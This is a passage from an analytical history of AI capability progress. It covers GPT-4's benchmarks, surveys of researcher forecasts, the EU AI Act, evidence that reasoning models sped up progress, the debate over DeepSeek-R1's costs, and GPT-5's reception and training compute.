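| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 70.0 | 75.2 | 86.4 |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 85.5 | 85.6 | 95.3 |
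| HumanEval (short programs) | 48.1 | 65.8 | 67.0 |
| DROP (reading and arithmetic) | 64.1 | 88.4 | 80.9 |
| GSM-8K (school mathematics) | 57.1 | 87.3 | 92.0 |

On these benchmarks, GPT-4 scored about 10 to 35 points higher than GPT-3.5. It was far ahead of the best earlier systems on MMLU and HellaSwag, barely ahead on HumanEval, and behind on DROP. Its school mathematics score should be discounted somewhat because OpenAI trained GPT-4 on some of that benchmark's training questions. GPT-4 was a large jump for a general-purpose model, but on some tasks its main achievement was that it needed no special tuning to do what tuned systems could already do.

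The exam results drew the most attention. On the bar exam, GPT-3.5 scored 213 out of 400 and GPT-4 scored 298, which OpenAI put at about the 10th and 90th percentiles of test-takers. But the two models got the same marks for writing on the Graduate Record Examination and on two high-school English exams, and both were in the bottom 5% at competitive programming. GPT-4 scored lower than GPT-3.5 on one mathematics contest for school students.

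A percentile depends on the comparison group, and GPT-4's reported bar exam percentile turned out to be on the high side. *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* (2025) summarises a reanalysis by Martínez, who placed GPT-4 at the 68th percentile of people taking the exam in July and the 45th percentile of qualified attorneys. On the written parts, it was at the 15th percentile of qualified attorneys.

Tests closer to ordinary use also showed smaller gains. *ChatGPT Participates in a Computer Science Exam* (2023) reports that switching ChatGPT from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 raised its mark on a university exam from 20.5 to 24 out of 40, about the average student's mark. The graders knew which answers came from GPT-4, so the difference is only approximate. In a blind comparison run by OpenAI on 5,214 prompts from users, reviewers preferred GPT-4's answer 70.2% of the time. On the Elo scale used for chess, that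 is a clear but far from overwhelming lead of about 150 points. Many everyday requests probably didn't need the extra ability.

Inside OpenAI, GPT-4 was much less of a surprise. The company had trained a series of small models in the same way and fitted a curve to their results:

L(C) = aC^b + c

OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final error by fitting the curve L(C) = aC^b + c to models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of its compute. C is the training compute, L is the model's average error in predicting text, and c is the part of the error that no amount of compute would remove. Because b is negative, the error falls towards c as compute grows. The prediction was accurate. OpenAI also used models with at most a thousandth of the compute to predict GPT-4's success rate on most of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, and recorded the predictions before training ended. It left out the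 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The predictions were good for five groups, but GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest one. Some abilities were still hard to predict. For example, GPT-4 did well on a task where OpenAI's earlier models had got worse as they grew.

These predictions show that GPT-4 was close to trend for its compute, but not whether it was close to trend for its date. As with AlphaGo, heavy spending may have brought the result forward. Outsiders couldn't check this because OpenAI kept GPT-4's size and training compute secret.

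### A year at the top

According to a retrospective in Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), GPT-4 had the highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index for 352 days, until Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus on 29 February 2024. The next-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted 98 days. Seventeen models have led since GPT-4, for a median of about seven weeks.

If other developers had kept improving at the usual pace, GPT-4's long lead would put it about ten months ahead of trend, after subtracting the seven weeks that a typical leader stays on top. But a lead can also last because other developers are slow. Epoch AI can't distinguish between these explanations because its public index doesn't score models from before 2023, so it has no earlier trend to compare GPT-4 with. Its count also treats any increase in the top score, however small, as a change of leader, which shortens some later leads.

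Progress seems to have been slow after GPT-4. OpenAI released GPT-4o 14 months later, but on Ho and colleagues' scale it was ahead of GPT-4 by only about four months of progress at the average rate. A large jump followed by a slow year fits a one-off rise better than a lasting change of pace, but this evidence is weak because there were so few leading models in 2023.

When GPT-4 was released, many people expected more powerful models to follow soon. On 22 March 2023, eight days after the release, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking developers to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. None of the leading companies agreed, but by Epoch's later scores, the industry still took another eleven months to release a better model.

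### What AI researchers expected

AI Impacts surveyed machine-learning researchers for their forecasts in 2016, 2022 and October 2023. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) report the 2023 results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They wrote to everyone they could reach who had published at six leading venues in 2022, offered $50 for taking part, and got 2,778 responses, a 15% response rate. The 2022 survey covered only two of those venues and had about a quarter as many participants.

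In its central question, AI Impacts asked respondents when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It also asked when machines would be able to do the same for every occupation. Each respondent gave three pairs of years and probabilities. AI Impacts fitted a smooth curve to each respondent's pairs, then averaged the curves.

| Forecast | 2022 survey | 2023 survey |
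|---|---|---|
| 10% chance, every task | 2029 | 2027 |
| 50% chance, every task | 2060 | 2047 |
| 50% chance, every occupation | 2164 | 2116 |

The 13-year shift on tasks stands out because the forecast had hardly moved before. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) describes the 2016 survey, in which the forecast from 352 respondents was 2061. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a separate survey from 2019, in which the forecast from newly contacted researchers was 2060. The forecast was still 2060 in the 2022 survey, two years after GPT-3 came out. Later forecasting panels have asked different people different questions, so their results don't extend the series.

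Small changes in wording affect the answers a great deal. AI Impacts asked half the respondents for the year by which they would give a 50% chance that machines could do every task, and the other half for the chance of this by certain years. Respondents put it 17 years away under the first wording and 34 years away under the second. Each survey used both wordings and weighted them equally, so wording can't explain the change between surveys. Even the 34-year figure was lower than the 2022 survey's combined figure of 37 years. But the gap between the wordings is larger than the shift between surveys that made the news, and the gap between the forecasts for tasks and for occupations is about 70 years. An occupation is hard to imagine as anything other than a collection of tasks, so many respondents probably had no settled date in mind.

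The shift also looks smaller when expressed as a probability. In the 2022 survey, the chance rose from 10% in 2029 to 50% in 2060. A straight line between those points gives about 33% by 2047, and the actual curve probably gives slightly more. The 2023 respondents gave 50% by 2047, an increase of roughly 15 percentage points. Because the curve is so shallow, this increase moved the date for a 50% chance 13 years earlier.

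Forecasts for specific tasks moved less. Of the 32 tasks that appeared in both surveys, such as folding laundry, 21 moved earlier and 11 moved later, with an average shift of one year earlier. A task only ten years away can't move 13 years earlier, so comparing proportions is fairer. The expected wait for machines that can do everything fell by about a third, from 37 years to 24. If a task was expected in ten years in 2022 and its date then moved one year earlier, the wait at the next survey would have been just under eight years, a fall of about a fifth. The broad forecast still moved more, which would be consistent with the year having changed researchers' general impression of AI more than their view of particular abilities.

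It is impossible to say exactly how much of this was due to ChatGPT, because no survey in the series took place between its release and GPT-4's, and the same period brought Anthropic's first Claude models, Google's Bard and two widely publicised letters about AI risk. AI researchers could already have tried GPT-3.5 through OpenAI's service for developers, so they should have learned less from ChatGPT than the public did. GPT-4 gave them more new evidence about ability. But the experienced researchers who tested GPT-3.5 on the bar exam were astonished by it, which suggests that people can have access to a model without knowing what it can do. GPT-4 and the general excitement probably account for much of the shift, and ChatGPT probably caused a good part of that excitement.

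A change in who answered is a less likely explanation, because where Grace and colleagues checked, participants from the two original venues gave much the same answers as everyone else. But people who chose to respond after such an eventful year may have differed from those who responded in 2022.

Researchers came to expect machines that could do every task to arrive sooner, but they did not come to expect a faster takeoff afterward. In 2016, 2022 and 2023, the median respondent gave a 20% chance that technological progress would become explosive within two years of such machines arriving.

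### Local officials in the United States

Elected officials reacted too. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler et al., 2025) reports answers to the same questions from spring 2022, before ChatGPT, and from May and June 2023. CivicPulse, a nonprofit, drew random samples of officials from counties, towns and townships with more than 1,000 residents. In total, 524 officials completed the first survey and 504 completed the second.

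The share who agreed that the government should regulate AI rose from 56% to 74%. Among Republicans the share rose from 43% to 68%, and among Democrats from 75% to 84%, though the difference between the parties' increases was not statistically significant. The second sample had slightly more Republicans, who support regulation less, so the change in party mix can't explain the overall rise.

Hatz and colleagues found no significant change in officials' answers to more specific questions about the effects they expected AI to have on jobs, surveillance and democracy, or about policies such as checking hiring software for bias. ChatGPT may have made officials feel that somebody should do something about AI without changing their views on what AI would do or which laws were needed.

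Small samples also partly explain why the results look stable. Every official answered the general question about regulation, but each saw only five of the fifteen policy questions, which left roughly 170 answers a year for each policy. A change of ten points could easily have gone undetected in samples that small. Answers did differ on AI's overall effect up to 2100, which 35% of officials expected to be negative in 2022 and 55% in 2023. But this question was also part of an experiment within the survey, which makes the two years harder to compare.

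The survey can't prove that ChatGPT caused the rise in support. Different people answered each time, so it can't show whether any individual changed their mind. It had no comparison group of officials who had missed the news about AI, and two surveys are too few to tell whether support was already rising. GPT-4, the pause letter and the arrival of popular image generators could also have affected officials' views. An 18-point rise in a year makes some connection with these events likely, but the survey can't separate ChatGPT's effect from the others.

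Legislators were already paying attention to AI before ChatGPT, but they became much more active afterwards. Hatz and colleagues cite 88 AI-related bills in the US Congress in 2022 and 181 in 2023. State legislators introduced 191 in 2023, of which 14 became law. President Biden issued an executive order on AI safety in October 2023. Most officials in the survey thought their local government was unlikely to face decisions about AI in the next few years, and most felt too poorly informed to make them.

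### The EU AI Act

The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before ChatGPT's release. The proposal regulated AI by use, with strict duties for sensitive areas such as hiring, and barely covered models with no particular purpose. National governments had noticed this gap by 2022, and the joint position they adopted on 6 December 2022 included provisions on general-purpose AI. ChatGPT had come out only six days earlier, too late to have shaped the text.

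ChatGPT and GPT-4 affected the negotiations over the EU's AI Act. In June 2023 the European Parliament added duties for developers of foundation models, large models that others can adapt to many uses. That autumn France, Germany and Italy argued against binding rules for these models. The final compromise, in December 2023, gave all developers of general-purpose models basic duties, such as documenting their models and publishing a summary of the training data. Under the compromise, a model is presumed to pose "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Developers of those models must also test them for serious dangers, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Without ChatGPT, Europe would still have had an AI law, and probably some provisions on general-purpose models, but rules this demanding would have been much less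 likely.

| Stage | Date | Months after ChatGPT | Leading model on the ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political agreement | December 2023 | 12 | GPT-4 |
| Act enters into force | 1 August 2024 | 20 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| Duties begin for new models | 2 August 2025 | 32 | o3-pro |
| Commission can enforce them | 2 August 2026 | 44 | GPT-5.5 Pro (as of July) |

Politicians reached their agreement within about a year of ChatGPT's release. More than half of the 44 months came after the Act was already in force, during a transition period. Legislators had included this period because developers needed time to prepare and the Commission had to set up an office and work out detailed guidance. The duties were legally binding for the last year of the transition, but the Commission could not yet fine developers for ignoring them.

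Over those two years, AI models gained 31 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, from 130 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 161 for GPT-5.5 Pro. At the 6 points a year that Epoch AI measured for non-reasoning models, that gain would have taken about five years. Epoch dates a 90% increase in the pace of progress to April 2024, four months after the political agreement, so legislators had chosen the two-year transition while progress was relatively slow. In April 2026, with enforcement still four months away, Anthropic announced that its Claude Mythos Preview could find software vulnerabilities on its own.

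The compute threshold has also become outdated. Ho and colleagues estimate that efficiency improves sixfold each year, though the estimate is very uncertain. At that rate, an ability that took 10^25 operations in December 2023 would take about 120 times fewer by August 2026. According to Epoch AI, the Chinese company Moonshot used about 5.8 × 10^24 operations to train Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026. That is little more than half the threshold, but the model scores 148, far above Claude 3.5 Sonnet and close to GPT-5. The Commission can classify a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, but it has to justify each classification.

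Legislators also based the threshold on training compute, when training accounted for most of the compute behind a model's abilities. Six weeks after the Act entered into force, OpenAI released its first reasoning models, which do much of their computation while answering.

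## Reasoning models and DeepSeek, September 2024 to January 2025

On 12 September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, the first reasoning models. On most measures, AI progress has been faster since around then. On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that anyone could download or use free of charge. R1 scored slightly lower than a model OpenAI had released a month earlier, but it set off a fall in the share price of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips. A week after R1's release, Nvidia lost about $590 billion of its stock-market value, more than any company had ever lost in a day.

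### How o1 was received

People did notice o1. News outlets had carried rumours about the project, under the code names Q* and Strawberry, for ten months, and major newspapers covered the release. o1 was the first model that OpenAI rated "medium" for the risk that it could help someone make biological or chemical weapons. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, cited the rating when urging California to adopt an AI safety bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed later that month. The American and British governments' AI safety institutes tested o1 before its full release in December.

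Specialists reacted more strongly on 20 December, when OpenAI announced results for its next reasoning model, o3. François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI reasoning test, called o3's score on the test a "step-function increase" in capability. Bengio was then finishing the *International AI Safety Report*, which about thirty governments had backed, and added a note about o3 because the main text was already out of date.

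For most of the public, though, o1 changed little, because OpenAI offered it only to paying customers and its biggest gains were in difficult mathematics, science and programming.

### Testing for a change of pace

In an April 2026 analysis, Epoch AI judged curves by how well they predicted later scores, because a flexible enough curve will fit almost any set of past scores. It used four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, an index it built from several mathematics tests, and another it built from WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems.

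The slowest-growing of the eight curves was a single straight line, and the fastest was a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a particular date. Four others steepened gradually, and another was a line whose slope could change once. The last was a pair of lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models.

For the ECI, Epoch first fitted each curve to data up to June 2024 and measured its error on later scores. It then repeated the process, adding one model at a time to the fitting data, until the end of the series. Epoch compared the curves mainly by their average error over the six months after each cut-off. It also left out individual models to check whether the result depended on a single release.

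The pair of lines predicted best on every measure except WeirdML. In that fit, reasoning models improved two to three times as fast as the others after their initial jump. But several of the steepening curves predicted almost as well, so the test is good evidence that progress became faster and much weaker evidence about the shape of the new trend. The shape matters for long-range forecasts, because two straight lines and a hyperbola can give similar forecasts for the next six months and very different ones for 2030.

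The pair of lines also benefited somewhat from hindsight, because Epoch sorted the models into two groups in 2026, when it already knew that the distinction had mattered. The term "reasoning model" also covers several changes that arrived within a few months of each other. Developers were using more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts, and their models were using more computation to answer each question. Epoch's analysis can't separate their effects.

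### Why the estimates differ

Epoch AI has published two sets of slopes for the ECI, one using data up to December 2025 and the other using the index as it stood on 1 September 2026.

| | Earlier estimate | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| First and last record-setting models | December 2021 to late 2025 | March 2023 to June 2026 |
| How the trend is divided | By date | By type of model |
| Can the score jump at the break? | No | Yes |
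| Old pace, points a year | 8 | 6 |
| New pace, points a year | 15 | 14 |
| Faster trend begins | April 2024 | September 2024 |

The earlier estimate gives a higher old pace partly because it includes the years before GPT-4, when scores were rising quickly. The later estimate starts with GPT-4 and so includes the slow year that followed.

The starting dates differ partly because the earlier method required the two lines to meet. If scores jumped in September 2024, the second line would have to start climbing before then to reach the new level. Epoch's 90% interval for the date of the break ran from March 2023 to August 2024, entirely before o1-preview came out. The evidence for any break in this earlier analysis was moderate. In repeated resampling, two lines did better than one in 80% to 90% of cases, depending on how heavily the comparison penalised the extra complexity.

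In the later estimate, the line for reasoning models starts 4.7 points above the line for other models, equal to almost nine months of progress at the old pace. The first reasoning models were slightly below their fitted line, about six to eight months ahead of the old trend. The full version of o1, released in December, was about sixteen months ahead.

Epoch's scores also suggest that progress sped up before reasoning models appeared. The best non-reasoning score rose very little in the year after GPT-4, then rose by 11 points in the next year, from Claude 3 Opus to GPT-4.5. The figure of 6 points a year is the average of those two years. At the faster year's rate, the jump in September 2024 equals about five months of progress, compared with nine at the average rate.

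Some of that year's fast progress may have been catch-up after the long pause that followed GPT-4. Developers may also have used methods from their reasoning models to improve their other models. Either way, o1 probably explains less of the change in pace than a neat division into two eras suggests.

### The time-horizon trend

METR's time horizons also grew faster, but without a clear jump at o1-preview. In the figures Epoch's earlier analysis used, the horizon rose from 6 minutes for Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to 19 minutes for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June. o1-preview reached 22 minutes in September, and an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was not a reasoning model, passed it in October with 30 minutes. The full o1 reached 39 minutes in December.

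Forecasters suspected a change of pace within about six months of o1-preview's release. In March 2025, Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They estimated that it had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and mentioned a possible speed-up in 2024, though the recent trend was based on only six models. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (July 2025) put the possible new doubling time at four months.

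Some forecasters had expected an even bigger change. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) recalls reasonably compelling arguments that a large increase in reinforcement learning could bring horizons of eight hours by August 2025. GPT-5 reached a little over two hours. Greenblatt put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025, so progress was faster than before, but not by much.

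The evidence became stronger in early 2026, when METR published new estimates based on more long tasks. According to *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about the update, horizons were doubling every three and a half months, or growing about tenfold a year instead of 3.3-fold. Even so, Cotra (2026) recalls in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* being unsure that January whether the recent doubling time was really shorter than the long-run one. Epoch's April analysis came 19 months after o1-preview.

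That delay was reasonable, given how many false alarms Ho and colleagues had found in their simulations. People who announced a new trend in late 2024 turned out to be right, but they had little data to support the claim.

### Reasons for doubt

WeirdML was the exception in Epoch's analysis because it showed no acceleration, and a single straight line predicted its scores best. On this benchmark, a model gets five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools. Epoch suggests that developers haven't focused their reinforcement learning on this kind of setting. Epoch also had only about a year of WeirdML scores from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a real change of pace.

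The other three measures are not fully independent of one another. All of them lean towards programming and mathematics, where reinforcement learning works best because a computer can check the answer. Progress may have sped up much less in work that is hard to check. Time horizons also closely track a general scale built from benchmarks, so the two partly measure the same thing.

METR's scale may also have exaggerated the speed-up in 2024. Its standard method assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes the task harder for AI by the same amount. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed results from 228 tasks and 26 models without this assumption, and found that difficulty hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes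 to five hours, though both are tenfold gains.

The best models crossed most of that easy stretch between GPT-4 and the end of 2024, so a small improvement in ability could have produced a large rise in the horizon. But if this were the whole explanation, growth should have slowed once the horizon passed 30 minutes. Instead, it rose from 39 minutes for o1 to 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 in eleven months, doubling about every four months.

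Other checks support the faster trend. AISI, the British institute that had tested o1, measured time horizons on its own cybersecurity tasks. Before Claude Mythos Preview, those horizons were doubling every 4.1 to 5.0 months, regardless of which single model AISI excluded. ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, accounting for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every case, though one kind of systematic error could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3.

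Another interpretation, from a reader of *METR Time Horizons*, is that reasoning models brought a large jump spread over several months, and the pace then returned to normal. The reader based this on the 80% horizons, which seemed to stall after GPT-4, rise quickly while developers were expanding reinforcement learning, and return to their earlier slope after o3. These figures are weak evidence for this interpretation, because reasonable changes to METR's method can double them for recent models.

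The post also predicts a slowdown in 2026 or 2027. Reinforcement learning started as a small part of the cost of training, so developers could expand it very quickly at first, but they can't keep doing so once it takes up a large share of their compute. The ECI showed no sign of a slowdown in the first half of 2026. The best score rose by 7.4 points between December and June, a rate of 15 points a year.

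### The sigmoid paper

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argued that the apparent exponential growth was already ending. They fitted METR's horizons with a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that looks exponential at first, then straightens and levels off. They found that the inflection point, where growth starts to slow, had come on 6 June 2025.

A sigmoid reaches half its final height at its inflection point. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of 91 minutes in April 2025 and xAI's Grok 4 had one of 110 minutes in July, so the curve should have been at roughly 100 minutes in early June. That implies a ceiling of about 200 minutes.

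The newest model in the paper's data was GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, with a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes. But on 19 December 2025, almost seven weeks before the paper appeared, METR had added Claude Opus 4.5, whose horizon of nearly five hours exceeded the ceiling. Its interval was wide enough to include the ceiling. On 20 February 2026, METR added Claude Opus 4.6, with a horizon of about 12 hours and an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, entirely above the ceiling.

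The 12-hour figure may be too high. METR found that it fell to 7 hours 11 minutes without the publicly available tasks. Fitting other reasonable curves lowered it by up to 35%, and a rough correction for errors in the human times lowered it by about 30%. Any one of these changes alone would still leave Opus 4.6 far above the plateau. Applying all three in full would bring it down to about 200 minutes, but they overlap, so that would count some of the same error more than once.

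The sigmoid had looked convincing because Ge and colleagues compared curves by squared error in minutes, which gives most of the weight to the newest models. Missing GPT-5.1-Codex-Max by 10% adds about 260 to the total, while missing GPT-4's five minutes by half adds about 6. METR had fitted its exponential to the logarithm of the minutes, so that equal percentage errors count equally. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that this difference makes the comparison unfair. METR also objects that the early part of a sigmoid looks just like an exponential, so tiny differences in the data can produce very different ceilings.

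Ge and colleagues proposed a second model, which has held up better than their first. It treats a horizon as the product of two abilities, one from the underlying language model and one from reasoning, each following its own sigmoid. One can keep rising while the other levels off, so their product can look like a single exponential. In their fit, the underlying language model's ability passed its inflection point in November 2024, and reasoning would pass its own in June 2026. The model stays close to METR's trend until about July 2026 and then flattens, so the horizon measured for Opus 4.6 is consistent with it.

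So far there is little sign of that flattening. By 1 September no model had beaten June's record on the ECI, which left the best score 2.7 points below trend, but gaps of that length had happened before. The November METR update by Kinniment and colleagues describes capabilities relevant to AI research as "improving rapidly". Ge and colleagues said they wanted to show how fragile exponential forecasts were, and did not offer a firm forecast of their own. It is still plausible that growth needs a new breakthrough whenever an old one stops producing gains.

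*The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, a May 2026 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, uses the paper as an example of calling the end of a trend too early. It suggests that someone who knows nothing about the cause of a trend should expect it to last about as long again as it already has. If rapid AI progress began in 2019, this gives a median of seven more years and a 22% chance of a change within two. But these figures depend on when the trend last changed. If that was September 2024, the trend was only 20 months old in May 2026, and the chance of another change within two years, in either direction, is about 55%.

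### DeepSeek-R1 and the fall in Nvidia's shares

DeepSeek had published most of the information behind the shock a month earlier. On 26 December 2024 it released V3, the non-reasoning language model on which it built R1, with a report that gave the computing time used to train it. The report drew attention from specialists but did not move markets. DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, and within a week its app was the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store. On 27 January Nvidia's shares fell by 17%.

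Investors feared that if a small Chinese company could match OpenAI for a few million dollars, the industry might need far fewer chips than they had assumed. The scores below come from Epoch's later ECI data, and the time horizons and compute figures come from the tables in its earlier analysis.

| Model | Released | ECI | 50% time horizon | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 | 19 minutes | 2.7 × 10^25 |
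| o1-preview | September 2024 | 136 | 22 minutes | Undisclosed |
| o1 | December 2024 | 143 | 39 minutes | Undisclosed |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 133 | 18 minutes | 3.4 × 10^24 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 140 | 27 minutes | 4.0 × 10^24 |

R1 was better than o1-preview, which was four months old, but worse than o1, so it did not advance what AI could do. It was about two months behind the trend for the best reasoning models.

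R1 was still a real jump in the capability of models people could download. Among the models Epoch scored, R1 came out only 25 days after V3, the previous best with public weights, and scored 6.6 points higher. The best non-reasoning models had been taking about a year to gain that much. R1 was also the first reasoning model many people tried, because OpenAI still charged for o1. They saw the progress since GPT-4o all at once and credited DeepSeek for it.

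### What DeepSeek's models cost

The widely cited training cost of about $5.6 million was for V3, not R1. DeepSeek calculated it by multiplying nearly 2.8 million hours of computing time on Nvidia's H800 chips by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. It stated that the figure excluded earlier research and experiments. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that the company had spent well over $500 million on chips. Many comparisons set the cost of this one training run against American companies' whole budgets.

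The figure for that one run is believable. A standard rule estimates training compute as

6 × active parameters × tokens

where active parameters are the ones the model uses for each piece of text, and tokens are the pieces of text in the training data. For V3, with 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens, this gives 3.3 × 10^24 operations. To do that in the stated time, the chips needed to run at only about 22% of their maximum speed, which is not suspiciously efficient. R1's additional training brought the total to about 4 × 10^24.

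Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued in a January 2025 essay, *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, that V3's cost was at best in line with the existing trend. He estimated that the cost of a given level of ability had been falling about fourfold a year. V3 was also somewhat weaker than the leading American models, which he counted as another factor of two. An eightfold saving over American models from a year earlier would therefore be normal. He wrote that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost "a few $10M's" to train, so the real saving was far less than the hundredfold that some headlines implied.

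Epoch's estimates do put the compute for Claude 3.5 Sonnet at about eight times that for V3, but they don't support Amodei's second factor. V3 did about as well as the June version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on both the ECI and METR's tasks. It was released six months after that version and, by Amodei's account, trained up to ten months after it. At fourfold a year, the expected saving over that time is two- to threefold. At the sixfold rate that Ho and colleagues estimated, it is 2.5- to 4.5-fold.

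By this calculation, V3 needed a quarter to half of the compute that the trend predicted, which puts it four months to a year ahead. The estimate is rough because Epoch inferred Sonnet's compute from Amodei's remark about its cost and from assumptions about chip prices. Amodei also had an interest in the question, since he ran a competitor and supported export controls. DeepSeek probably did very good engineering and was moderately ahead of the trend, by more than Amodei acknowledged but far less than investors feared.

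DeepSeek's low prices added to the impression. It charged $2.19 per million output tokens for R1, while OpenAI charged $60 for o1. But prices also depend on profit margins and competition, and OpenAI had very few competitors until R1 appeared.

Cheaper training did not reduce demand for chips afterwards. Developers used the savings to train better models, total training compute kept growing, and Nvidia's shares reached a new record in June 2025. Some of the January fall in its share price may still have been justified, since investors had also learned that a leading model could face a free competitor within weeks.

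### The response in Washington

American politicians reacted within days, though nothing comparable had followed o1. On 27 January President Trump called DeepSeek's release a "wake-up call" for American industry. Two days later Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill to ban trade in AI technology with China, which critics said could make it a crime to download R1. In early February Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Darin LaHood introduced a bill to keep DeepSeek off federal devices. Texas had already banned it from state devices.

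The bans on government devices were about user data, which DeepSeek stored in China, and would have made as much sense for a weaker or more expensive chatbot. Hawley's bill is harder to reconcile with the measurements. R1's weights were already public, so a ban could not have undone the release, and American companies still had better models.

The debate over export controls depended more on the facts about R1. Some people argued that DeepSeek had shown the controls were useless, while others wanted stricter ones. The leaders of the House committee on China asked the White House to consider restricting the H20, a less powerful Nvidia chip that could still be legally sold in China. The administration began requiring licences for it in April 2025, then agreed in July to let sales resume.

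DeepSeek's success was poor evidence that the existing export controls had failed. Nvidia had designed the H800 to comply with the controls of October 2022, and the United States extended the controls to cover it a year later. V3 and R1 therefore mostly reflected what a company could do with chips it had bought under the older rules. Amodei argued that greater efficiency makes chips more valuable, because whoever has the most can use the same methods on a larger scale.

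DeepSeek later fell further behind. On the ECI, R1 was two months behind the trend for the best models, V3.2 was about seven months behind in December 2025, and V4-Pro was about nine months behind in April 2026. A shortage of chips is one possible reason, but the company's own choices or faster progress by its American rivals could produce the same gap.

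## GPT-5 and the coding agents that followed, August 2025 to early 2026

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, about half a year after DeepSeek released R1, and many people took it as a sign that AI progress was stalling. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 on 24 November, and within weeks programmers were describing an upheaval in their profession. The two models have the same score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

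### A disappointing model that was on trend

The launch of GPT-5 went badly. *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence* reported that OpenAI made GPT-5 the only option in ChatGPT without warning. GPT-5 was a family of models, and a program called a router chose which one answered each question. The router failed immediately, and OpenAI had to restore the earlier models for paying customers. Many people's first impressions of GPT-5 probably came from its weaker versions.

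Specialists weren't impressed either. Wildeford's *GPT-5* described the reaction of testers with good track records as "meh". The mathematician Daniel Litt noticed no improvement in mathematical work, and Jesse Richardson, a leading election forecaster, didn't find the model good at forecasting elections. *Slaughterhouse GPT-5* (2025), an article in Puck, described a slowdown from giant leaps to incremental gains as a defining feature of the industry. Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt* replied that this story was wrong and that expectations had shaped what people saw.

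GPT-5 scored 150.0 on the ECI, and Epoch AI's trend line for reasoning models gives 150.1 for its release date. The testers were right that the improvement was incremental, as almost every other improvement had been in the previous two years. Nine models held the record between GPT-4 and GPT-5, and the best score rose by 24 points over those ten steps, an average of 2.4 per step. GPT-5 beat the previous record holder, o3-pro, by 2.5 points. An older version of the index put GPT-4 seven points above GPT-3.5, though with wide margins of error. If OpenAI and its competitors had released nothing between GPT-4 and GPT-5, the public would have seen the 24-point rise all at once.

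The name also raised expectations. People remembered how far GPT-4 had been ahead of its predecessors and expected a similar jump from GPT-5, but many then compared it with o3, which was less than four months old. GPT-5's improvement over GPT-4 was roughly comparable to the earlier jump. Epoch AI calculated that GPT-5's 50% time horizon was 25 times GPT-4's, while GPT-4's had been 36 times GPT-3's. GPT-5 came out about 29 months after GPT-4, and GPT-4 about 33 months after GPT-3, so the horizon doubled roughly every six months in both periods.

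This comparison is harder to make on ordinary benchmarks, because models had reached top scores on most tests that GPT-3 could do at all. Epoch compared each model with its predecessor on prominent tests of the time that were difficult for the predecessor. It found dramatic gains in both cases but acknowledged that choosing the tests was subjective.

### Less training compute than GPT-4.5

GPT-5 did break with the past in one respect, its training compute. OpenAI had used about 100 times more compute for each new generation of GPT, and Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* puts the amount needed to continue the pattern at 10^27 operations. GPT-5 probably used less than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released only that February. To people who believed that progress came from making models bigger, this looked like an admission that the approach had stopped working.

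Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) gives a different explanation. Developers first pre-train a model to predict huge amounts of text, then shape its behaviour in post-training, for example with reinforcement learning. Until reasoning models appeared, developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. The methods used to train reasoning models made post-training so productive that a model could reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training compute.

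In Epoch's illustration, a developer that once spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could get the same result after cutting pre-training to $20 million. OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. But that would have required more experiments and more training data, and Anthropic was already ahead in coding. Epoch thinks OpenAI did as much post-training on a smaller model as it had time for. The resulting model scored 12 points higher than GPT-4.5 on the ECI.

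These figures cover only the final training run. Epoch estimates that OpenAI's total spending on compute for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

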